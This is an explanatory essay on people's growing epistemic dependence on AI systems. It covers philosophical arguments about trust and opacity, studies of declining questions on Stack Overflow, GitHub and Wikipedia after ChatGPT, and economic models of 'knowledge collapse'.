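# Dependence on advanced AI for knowledge, and the case for keeping inquiry human-led

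## What it means to depend on AI for knowledge

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone or something else for beliefs whose grounds one cannot check oneself. Patients depend on doctors in this way, doctors depend on pharmacologists, and almost everyone depends on strangers for what they believe about the age of the universe or the safety of a bridge. People now depend on AI systems in the same way. They ask them many questions they would once have asked a colleague, and researchers use them to write software, analyse data and prove theorems. If the answers become good enough, people may ask one another less, investigate less and train fewer investigators. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and how much it would matter.

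In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, computer scientist Heidari and philosopher of science Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, whether with a vaccine that works or a proof that a computer can check line by line. The oracle gives no explanation, and people may be unable to find one themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use its answers, but they ask whether anyone would still have a reason to do science. Somebody would have to decide what to ask and what to do with the answers, and nobody could carry on the oracle's work if it disappeared.

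Heidari and Mohseni deliberately make the oracle better than any existing system. They assume that AI does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, so that their argument will still hold if today's flaws are fixed. They assume only that the AI is competent, and leave open whether it pursues human ends.

The thought experiment raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people would inquire less if they had such a machine, which only evidence about behaviour can settle. The second is whether less inquiry would be a loss. People do very little long division now and few of them mind, so anyone who thinks a decline in some kind of inquiry is bad needs to explain why. The third is what rules, institutions or designs could prevent the loss, and what drawbacks those measures would have. Answering one question doesn't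 settle the others, but all three depend on whether relying on a machine differs in kind from relying on other people, as everyone already does.

### Inquiry, knowledge and understanding

Inquiry means posing a question, investigating it and judging the answer. Receiving an answer is not inquiry, but it can lead to inquiry. For example, a person who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot and then checks it against the medical literature has begun to inquire.

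Inquiry is human-led when people choose the questions, can explain and contest the results, and answer for the conclusions, whatever tools they use. Heidari and Mohseni's paper is a good test case for this definition because it ends with an unusually full account of how they wrote it. Heidari produced the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then added about 120 works to her reading list of 18, suggested the wording of the paper's central test, and drafted several sections from points supplied by Heidari and Mohseni, who then edited the drafts. The paper still counts as human-led if they can defend every step of it themselves. They propose the same standard for other researchers, for whom being able to answer for the work without AI matters more than whether they used it.

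On the usual philosophical analysis, knowledge is true belief held for good reasons, and a person can acquire it just by hearing it from a reliable source. Understanding is a grasp of why something is so, which people show by explaining it, criticising it and applying it to new cases. A person can know something without fully understanding it. Psychiatrists, for example, know from clinical trials that lithium steadies mood, and they prescribe it, but they still have no complete account of how it works. Knowing that it works is little help in designing a safer drug that would do the same.

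Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that someone has checked by methods the research community accepts, such as replication. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The effect of lithium, for example, is verified but only partly understood.

They divide understanding into three abilities: to explain a claim along with its assumptions and limits, to challenge it and reject it if necessary, and to keep exercising the relevant skills without relying entirely on one AI system. They expect heavy use of AI to erode people's skills and their ability to challenge claims more readily than their ability to explain them, because people can often follow an AI-generated result once they see it. They also attribute understanding to communities rather than individuals, since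 no scientist grasps all of a large field. But a community in which nobody grasped anything would not understand its field, so they require that its human members hold the understanding between them and pass it on to new members.

### Why it can be rational to take an expert's word

Most of this dependence is old, and there is a well-known argument that it is nothing to be ashamed of. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began by listing things he believed but could not show to be true, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after years of training.

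Hardwig's argument uses two people, A and B, and a claim, *p*. A has investigated the matter and has evidence for *p*. B has none, but knows that A has the training and has done the work, and so has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too. He holds that B's belief is rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never become competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. (Hardwig himself believed in relativity, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the work behind the theory.) Anyone who denied this would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational, and accept the odd result that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

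Hardwig argues that if A is better placed than B to judge *p*, then B does worse by making up his own mind than by deferring, so that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". B may raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether they are good ones. B can ask other experts about A, but then he depends on them too. He can sometimes refuse to defer for reasons that concern A and not *p*, such as that A has a financial interest in the answer, is lying, or is covering for a colleague. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter less among A's fellow experts, because they can test the argument itself and so will find out a dishonest colleague.

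Scientists are also in B's position for most of their working lives. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics article with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 did not know how a given number in the article was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

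Hardwig offers two accounts of how a result can be known when nobody holds all the evidence for it. A person may be able to know it "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding it. Or perhaps the community knows the result and no individual does. He leaves the choice to the reader, but suspects that communal knowledge will be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows a thing understands it and has the evidence.

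The choice makes little practical difference for particle physics but a large one for the oracle. If vicarious knowledge is possible, a person with good reason to believe the oracle can know that its answers are true. If knowledge belongs to communities that hold the evidence between them, nobody can know this, because the community doesn't have the evidence. Hardwig wrote that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence, so his article supports dependence on machines less than a quick reading suggests.

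One can dispute that conclusion. Hardwig needed the chain to end this way partly because he held that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for *p*. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but holds that their testimony can be evidence. If a reliable expert's word counts as evidence, a well-tested machine's output might too, and the chain could end with the machine.

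### Whether an opaque system can take the expert's place

An obvious difference between the expert and the machine is that nobody can follow how the machine arrives at its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses his definition, under which a process is opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on the result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of it. A microscope is opaque to a biologist who has never studied optics, but she could fix that by reading a textbook. She could not learn to follow the computations inside a large simulation or a trained neural network, because they are too many and too fast for a human mind. Boge and Paul Grünke have added a further grade,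 fundamental opacity, for processes that no one at all can know in full.

Opacity cannot be the whole objection, because people are opaque too. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that human minds are often opaque, in Humphreys' sense, to one another and to themselves. He adds that someone could often trace the steps behind an opaque result, but not in time for the decision. Koskinen replies that a scientific claim needs a public justification that others can examine, however the researcher reached the idea, and that what goes on in the researcher's head does not count as one. An opaque system may produce a claim that has no independent justification. For the same reason, she does not object to researchers using such a system to suggest a hypothesis and then testing it by other means.

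Koskinen's main argument concerns trust, which philosophers commonly distinguish from reliance: a climber relies on her rope, but it cannot betray her as a person could. Scientists who cannot check each other's work have to trust their colleagues to have recorded the data honestly and made acceptable decisions where the method left room for choice. Such trust is appropriate only towards agents who can answer for what they do. Koskinen argues that instruments have never caused difficulty here because there was always someone who understood them and took responsibility for them. There is no such person for an essentially opaque AI system. She gives the example of a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues in 2018, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would notice if her software labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might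 well miss an equally serious error that was less obvious, and even the developers could not tell her where to look for it.

Koskinen calls these systems highly useful and does not tell scientists to stop using them. She concludes only that philosophers have no account that fits both the way scientists now work and the trust on which their work is generally agreed to depend.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that the existing account is adequate. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. He argues that researchers who rely on an opaque system do not need to trust it, but they do need good empirical evidence, gathered by trustworthy people, that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. AlphaFold2 suits his case because structural biologists could test it in the blind prediction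 contest they have held every two years since 1994. In the 2020 round, many of its predictions were nearly indistinguishable from structures measured in laboratories, and nobody had to see inside the network to learn this. On Ortmann's account, researchers still need to trust other people, but those people are the ones who test the system rather than someone who understands all of it.

Other work is closer to Ortmann's position than to Koskinen's, with reservations. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts that science needs trust between agents but denies that this requires fully transparent AI. A practical reason to agree with him is that if nobody could answer for a system without understanding all its workings, a company could escape responsibility for a product by saying its own engineers didn't understand it. *Foundation models for research* (2025) reserves the word "trust"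 for people and organisations and speaks only of "reliance" on models, to keep responsibility clear. Duede grants that scientists can have good reasons to believe deep learning is reliable, but holds that the basis for this belief is philosophically new. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) finds that AlphaFold forces a choice among three claims that each look plausible: that its predictions are scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they follow from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper rejects only the third.

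Ortmann seems to have the better case on the narrow question of whether biologists may rely on AlphaFold2. But his answer depends on two things that the users of an oracle might lack. One is an independent way to check. The blind contest works because a laboratory can measure a protein's structure without the program's help. Where no other method can reach the answer, people have to extrapolate from the cases they could check. The other is a supply of competent testers. Schliesser, drawing on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that an answer without its steps is fragile, and that at the research frontier someone very skilled has to check it. He expects checking to become more difficult and expensive as AI solves the easy problems. Building machines to do the checking leaves a similar difficulty, since people must maintain those machines, which will also be opaque. So reliance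 on AI may pose no new problem in principle, but only while a community keeps producing people who can evaluate it.

Heidari and Mohseni object to Ortmann on different grounds. When a layperson depends on a human expert, someone in the community still has the understanding the layperson lacks, and others can question, contradict and hold that expert to account. When everyone depends on a machine whose output no human understands, no one in the community has that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but it does not amount to understanding, which they regard as an aim of science in its own right. Their position is therefore more compatible than it looks with Ortmann's account of when reliance is reasonable, since it concerns what is missing even then. A reader who wants only true and useful answers from science can still side with Ortmann, so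 Heidari and Mohseni's reply depends on a separate argument about the value of understanding.

In Hardwig's account, deferring to experts is tolerably safe because their peers can test their arguments and expose bad ones. An AI system that outperformed every human across an entire subject would have no human peers. A layperson could still suspect that the company behind it had an interest in the answer, but no expert could confirm or dispel that suspicion by judging the argument on its merits.

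Unlike the oracle, which explains nothing, a chatbot will keep explaining if asked, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives a reason to think that they often will not. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can reliably pass on information whose grounds someone else established, but Hila denies that they have reflective justification of their own for it. When correct information is easy to get, people have less reason to work through its grounds. If many people do less of this work, a society ends up with more correct beliefs but fewer people who can say what supports them. This prediction comes from a theory of justification and is not based on measurements, and it could fail if users turned out to find explanations as attractive as answers.

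### What is different about losing understanding to AI

Heidari and Mohseni care about whether a research practice leaves the community more or less able to explain, contest and continue its own work. They raise the objection to their own view that science has lost understanding before and gone on perfectly well, so the alarm about AI may only be attachment to the way people happen to have done research so far. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does for them. Heidari and Mohseni concede that understanding comes in degrees and that no community has ever had all of it, and they do not ask anyone to keep to traditional methods.

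Proponents of human-led inquiry see two differences between AI and the earlier losses. When researchers stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to other people. A physicist who could not build a detector, for example, had colleagues who could. AI can take over a task without anyone acquiring the understanding that the previous workers had. AI can also, in principle, perform the entire cycle of research, including the criticism by which people would otherwise catch its errors, whereas statistical software automated a particular step and left people to judge the results.

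Neither difference is inevitable. The claim about the past holds only "usually", and Heidari and Mohseni do not try to measure how often understanding vanished when a craft died out. A community could also pay people to study what a machine has found. The point about scope seems more serious because it concerns how a community would notice that something had gone wrong, but it applies only to the extent that AI runs the whole cycle.

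It is uncertain how far that was the case in early October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni report that systems already exist that propose hypotheses, analyse data and write up the results, and they also cite studies of how such systems fail. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes current AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) as assistants rather than mere tools. In March 2026 Schliesser wrote that the leading language models had become interesting research assistants in his own field only the month before, and that they still made things up, often in ways a reader could not catch at a glance. Mathematics seems to be further along. Heidari and Mohseni think machines can now carry out nearly all of the execution in formal fields, and they cite OpenAI's release in October 2026 of a large set of new results from an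 internal model, many with machine-checkable proofs. None of this measures how much research AI carries out from start to finish.

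## Whether people consult each other less when AI can answer

Researchers have no oracle to experiment with, so they have to look for indirect signs of whether people inquire less when a machine can answer them. The easiest sign to observe is how often people ask each other questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers have counted questions on public forums, comments between programmers and citations between scientific papers. Most of the evidence comes from software, because programmers often ask for help in public and chatbots became useful to them early. Programmers now ask far fewer questions in public, but it is much harder to tell whether people also investigate less.

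### Why people ask the machine first

A programmer who gets an error message she doesn't recognise can ask a colleague, a forum or a chatbot. Her choice will depend on how good an answer she expects, how long it will take and how asking will make her look. The colleague may know her project, but he is busy and she may not want to seem ignorant. Strangers on a forum may take hours to reply. The chatbot replies in seconds, and she can ask it without embarrassment. It can be the sensible first choice even if its answers are somewhat worse, because she can still ask the colleague if it fails. If many people reason this way, their colleagues will hear mainly the questions that the chatbot couldn't answer.

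This assumes that she can recognise a bad answer. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) cites research in which non-experts had the most trouble judging whether a chatbot's information was correct. Beginners also have the most to lose by looking foolish, so those with the most reason to ask an AI rather than a person may be the least able to check its answers.

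Asking other people for help was unusually unpleasant on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and vote on one another's answers. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* describes complaints that moderators rebuked people for "stupid questions" and shut down discussions by marking questions as duplicates. PPC Land (2026) mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. ChatGPT was polite and answered every question, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out, and its answers were about as good as Stack Overflow's because it had been trained on them.

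Asking a person can also produce more than an answer. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, note that public exchanges build up into an archive that helps people who never took part, whereas nobody else can search or criticise a private conversation with a chatbot. Asking also brings people into contact, and Burtch and colleagues point out that mentoring, collaboration and finding work depend on such contact. The person asked may see that the question is the wrong one, for example when someone wants to speed up code she doesn't need, though a chatbot can do this too. Finally, the expert learns what other people don't know. A programmer who gets the same question five times has good reason to rewrite her instructions. When people ask a chatbot, this information goes to the company that runs it.

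When someone asks an expert, the record of the exchange and what the expert learns from the question mostly benefit other people, so the asker has little reason to consider them. Asking an AI instead may be right for her and still leave the community worse off. Models of how shared knowledge could shrink start from this possibility.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had an effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's role in the decline. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) therefore compared the site with four forums where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were for programmers, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and a Chinese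 site called Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which the early ChatGPT did badly. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change on the other forums after ChatGPT's release from the change on Stack Overflow over the same weeks. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the forums equally.

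In the six months after the release, Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts than expected from this comparison, and the gap had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since some people on the other forums were surely using ChatGPT too. But these figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which was statistically significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use, so the early evidence that people were asking less is weaker than the overall figures imply.

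The later counts leave no doubt that they were asking less on this site. PPC Land gives these totals from Stack Overflow's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In the first seven months of 2026, the site received about as many questions as it had in two days of 2016. It received 1,442 in July, and *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (CNews, 2026), published in late October, reported 808 for that month so far. The counts exclude deleted questions, so the older totals are too low by an unknown amount.

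It is harder to say how much of this decline is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not extend their comparison past the first months, because chatbots got better at mathematics and became available in Russia and China, which left no unaffected forum to compare with. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, does not attribute the whole fall since 2022 to AI, because the site's moderators went on strike in 2023 and its policy on AI-written content changed afterwards.

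Differences between topics are more informative, because one would expect questions about every programming language to fall at a similar rate if people had left over rude moderators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead found larger falls for languages with more public code for a chatbot to learn from, and Burtch and colleagues found much the same. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 languages for three years after ChatGPT's release. By the end, total questions were about 80% below the level predicted by the earlier trend, and the languages with the most questions before ChatGPT had lost the most. Moderators may have closed more duplicates in popular languages, but it is hard to see why that would have started to matter so much more at the end of 2022.

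Researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, compared with more than a fifth for people who had previously posted 1 to 100 times.

Kim and colleagues sorted users by what they had mainly done in the year before ChatGPT's release. Those who had mainly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Those who had mainly answered gave fewer answers but asked about as many questions as before. The first group's answers became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, and askers accepted them less often. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within a week of the release, but this pattern suggests that some people who asked a human got a chatbot's answer anyway.

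### Why Reddit held up better, and what happened to Wikipedia

Burtch and colleagues studied posting on Stack Overflow and in Reddit communities that cover the same programming topics. They compared the period between October 2022 and March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly on Stack Overflow, while the Reddit communities showed no detectable change. They also used the traffic of other popular websites to estimate how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. Its actual traffic was about a million people a day, or 12%, below that estimate.

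Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit. People go there partly for one another's company, which is harder for a chatbot to replace than a code sample. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure social ties. It relied on earlier research that describes Reddit's developer communities as more sociable, and the two sites differ in other ways that could matter, such as how strictly they police questions. The data also end less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Kim and colleagues cite a later study in which Reddit newcomers posted more in communities about factual subjects, while experts posted less in some communities with many loyal members. If social ties protected a forum, we would expect the loyal communities to have held up best. Still, the contrast with Reddit makes it unlikely that programmers were simply losing interest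 in online communities.

PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, although automated programs that collect pages pushed total visits up. Reading an encyclopedia isn't consulting a person, but every volunteer editor was once a reader, so fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors. Kim and colleagues cite research that found that views and edits both fell more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would say. That pattern is clearer evidence than the overall traffic that people are using ChatGPT in place of Wikipedia.

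Some readers rely on AI instead of sources like Wikipedia without choosing to, because Google now shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Chrome users clicked through to ordinary websites 39.8% less often when a summary appeared, and did not rate the experience any better. In such cases, people turn away from human sources because of how a company arranges a page, without comparing them with the AI summary.

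### Whether programmers still ask their colleagues

People may now be asking their questions somewhere other than a public forum. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that the question-and-answer format does not suit some of the ways people now learn and collaborate. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, said in the same article that he used to visit the site ten times a day but now usually reads Google's AI summary. When he does click through to a website, it is generally GitHub, where programmers store their code and discuss its faults in public.

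Those discussions do not seem to have simply moved to GitHub, because discussion fell there too. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers on the site from 2019 to 2025. Their average output rose from 89 to 119 commits (saved changes to code) a quarter, while their comments on other people's projects fell from 4.8 to 3.2 a quarter and the number of different people they dealt with fell from 7.4 to 5.6. Comments that contained a question or a request for help dropped by 43%, but first contacts with someone new dropped by only 18.5%. This is roughly what one would expect if people used AI for answers but still needed other people for introductions.

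Jiang's main result is that the link between a developer's output and public exchanges weakened by about 44% after the middle of 2022. Before then, developers usually had more public exchanges in quarters when they produced more. Part of the weakening may be an artefact, because AI can produce many commits without the developer doing more. When Jiang counted only contributions that another person had to review, the weakening was about a third smaller.

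He also surveyed some of these developers, and 58.2% of the 237 who gave usable answers said they asked other developers for help less often since starting to use AI tools. One wrote that they used to message colleagues about unfamiliar software and now ask Claude, which suggests that developers asked each other fewer questions in private too. The link between output and public exchange weakened about 40% more among people who used AI for over an hour a day than among those who used it for under half an hour.

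Only 8.6% of the developers Jiang invited took part, though, and they chose when to adopt AI. Over the same years, GitHub added an AI assistant to its pages and moved some discussions to a separate section that Jiang did not track. He considers these changes the most serious rival explanation. Jiang picked freelancers because no manager tells them to review a colleague's code, so any effect should be easiest to see among them. Office workers with regular meetings, or students with teachers, might keep asking people for help even if freelancers do so less.

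### What AI has done to contact between scientists

The largest study of science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find those that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. Tested against a sample that experts labeled by hand, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper with no false positives. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

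Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used AI and went on to lead a project did so 1.37 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may simply have taken up AI sooner, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. But the advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers.

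To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that places each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The most likely reason they found is that AI needs data, so scientists who use it concentrate on topics with plentiful data. The figure is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a 4.63% drop in the topics covered by science as a whole, which would hardly be possible when AI papers made up less than 1% of the total.

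Hao and colleagues also report that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. This figure measures citations rather than direct consultation. Papers that cite the same earlier paper cite each other 22% less often if the earlier paper used AI. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on the same popular paper and take little notice of one another. They also found that some papers that didn't cite each other were on almost the same subject, which suggests duplicated work. But pairs that didn't cite each other were about ten times as common as pairs that did, so some near-duplicates would turn up by chance.

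None of these figures would capture a scientist who asks a chatbot about statistics instead of the colleague next door. Most of the AI in the study could not have answered her, because it consisted of programs that sort images or find patterns in data. Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary. Their figures on team size may be more relevant. AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, and most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per paper rather than 2.89. Smaller teams give their members fewer people to ask and junior scientists fewer places to learn, though mostly computational work may always have needed fewer people.

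### Whether people ask less or just ask elsewhere

The fall in public questions would matter less if only trivial ones had disappeared, such as how to sort a list, which people have already asked many times. Han and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 questions about the programming language Python for each day from November 2020 to November 2025. They used a language model to grade the questions for difficulty, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human graders agreed. Basic questions averaged about a third of the sample before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years after its release. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where a chatbot has the most material to draw on.

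These are shares of a total that was collapsing. If the Python shares held for the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and fewer than 2,000 in December 2025. Measured against the downward trend from before ChatGPT, the fall is much smaller, but still more than a quarter. So people also stopped bringing most of their hard questions to the site, but later or more slowly than the easy ones. Some evidence from the first months after ChatGPT's release pointed the same way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that votes for new posts had hardly changed, which they would not have expected if ChatGPT had been replacing only poor posts.

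Han and colleagues point out that beginners traditionally got into technical fields through simple problems. The thousandth question about sorting a list added nothing to the archive, but it may have been the asker's first contact with other programmers.

AI has also created new things to ask about. The share of Python questions about using OpenAI's models in one's own programs grew almost nineteenfold, though only from 0.008% to 0.15%. Kim and colleagues found that users who had mainly answered questions before ChatGPT turned more often to new and fast-growing topics when they asked questions themselves. Quick answers could also lead people in general to ask more, since someone who gets a reply in seconds may ask a follow-up question that she would never have troubled a colleague with. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge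 in the use of language models for knowledge-related tasks. People may well be asking more questions in total than they did in 2022, while putting far fewer of them to other people in public.

Counting questions is a poor way to measure inquiry, since programmers could always copy code from Stack Overflow without reading the explanation, and they can test a chatbot's claims without speaking to anyone. To find out whether people inquire less, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether they check the answers they get and can explain them afterwards. Jiang's records of public activity could not show this, but a few of the developers he surveyed worried about inquiring less. One, who had learned a great deal from reading other people's discussions, wrote, "Now I just generate code and move on."

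## How shared knowledge can shrink while individual answers improve

Asking a chatbot can be the right choice for each person and still leave everyone with less shared knowledge. Several researchers have modelled when the losses from this trade-off exceed the gains. Their models show what would have to be true for shared knowledge to shrink, but they are not evidence that it is shrinking.

### An early model of narrowing

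Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a community whose members could learn by traditional methods or by a cheaper, AI-assisted method. He represented the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional methods could find ideas from anywhere under the curve, but the AI returned only those from the middle. Members chose whichever method benefited them more, and the community estimated the truth from its 100 most recent findings. When AI content was discounted by 20%, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

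Within a single generation, the community lost rare knowledge at the tails, but the loss then stopped growing. The more serious damage came when new generations mistook the narrowed picture they had inherited for all there was to know. Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to mean this loss of variety, which a community could suffer while its answers to common questions stayed as good as ever. He thinks people can resist it by seeking out rare knowledge, if they see enough value in doing so.

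### What one person's learning adds for everyone else

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same phrase for a more drastic outcome. In their model, a community can lose all its useful shared knowledge even though its members get excellent advice from AI.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's case. An investor needs to know both how bonds differ from shares and how much risk she can afford. They assume that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted every symptom but misunderstands the disease may still be unable to treat it.

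People usually acquire both kinds of knowledge together. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and learns something that would help others if she wrote it up. She gets the whole benefit of the fix but almost none of the benefit of the write-up, so only the fix affects how hard she works. Economists call this ignored benefit to others an externality. In the model, each contribution to general knowledge is too small for anyone to consider, but together these contributions keep the community's knowledge up to date.

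Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the evidence settles the truth. In the next period it becomes X', given by

1/X' = 1/(X + gE) + m

Here E is the community's total learning effort, g is the general knowledge that each unit of effort produces, and m is how much the world changes between periods, as when new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. If nobody learns, X falls every period.

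A person's knowledge of her own case, Y, has three sources:

Y = b + he + A

She would know b without trying, her effort e adds he, and the AI's advice adds A, its accuracy. Her payoff is

wG(X) + (1 − w)G(X)G(Y) − cost of effort

where G(X) is the chance that she is close enough to the truth about the general matter, G(Y) is the same for her own case, and w is the share of the possible gain that she can get from general knowledge alone.

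Take w as zero, and suppose that she has a 90% chance of being right about the general matter and a 60% chance of being right about her own case. She decides well 54% of the time. Good AI advice raises the 60% to 95%, and her success rate rises to about 86%. If everyone then learns less and the 90% eventually drops to 50%, her successors will succeed less than 48% of the time, although nobody has ever had better advice about their own case. (These percentages are invented, but the multiplication is the model's.)

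AI advice reduces people's effort to learn because further study adds little once their answer is nearly right. A fall in general knowledge also reduces effort, since knowing your own circumstances is less useful if you don't understand the subject. A drop in effort can therefore lead to further drops.

### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether shared knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is 4.

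Below 4, general knowledge settles at a single positive level from any positive starting point. More accurate AI lowers that level but cannot bring it to zero. Above 4, there is a tipping point: communities that start with more general knowledge than this all settle at the same positive level, and those that start with less eventually lose it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the positive level, until at some accuracy the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start.

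The figure of 4 comes from the case where the stock, X, is already small. The effort needed to maintain it is then proportional to X², whereas the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort made to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock cuts the effort made only to a half, so the stock recovers.

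This threshold depends on the form of the equations. For example, it doubles to 8 if people's contribution to general knowledge grows only with the square root of their effort. Even an elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. That seems unlikely in medicine, where students must complete years of training whether or not a chatbot could answer the exam questions. It is more plausible for unpaid answers on a forum. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) notes that no one has measured this elasticity, although the model's results depend on it. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow is consistent with a high elasticity, but it doesn't show how much effort people put into learning in private.

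Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that its generations never overlap, and argues that a more realistic population would change the results about stability. The equation for X suggests one way this could happen. If even a few people keep learning out of curiosity, however good the AI becomes, E never reaches zero and the stock never collapses to zero, though it could still fall a long way.

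### How accurate the advice should be

At any given level of general knowledge, better advice can only help the person who receives it. The harm comes later, when people inherit less general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as the AI becomes more accurate, long-run welfare first rises and then falls, because improving already good advice helps less and less, while losing general knowledge hurts more as it becomes scarcer. As accuracy increases without limit, welfare drops to the level of a community that knows nothing.

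That last result is hard to take literally. It requires an AI that tells an investor exactly which portfolio suits her but adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of finance, and ordinary chatbots already explain finance to anyone who asks. Acemoglu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that books, the internet and other people had spread general knowledge well before AI. They also try a version in which better AI improves the pooling of what people learn, but general knowledge still disappears in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

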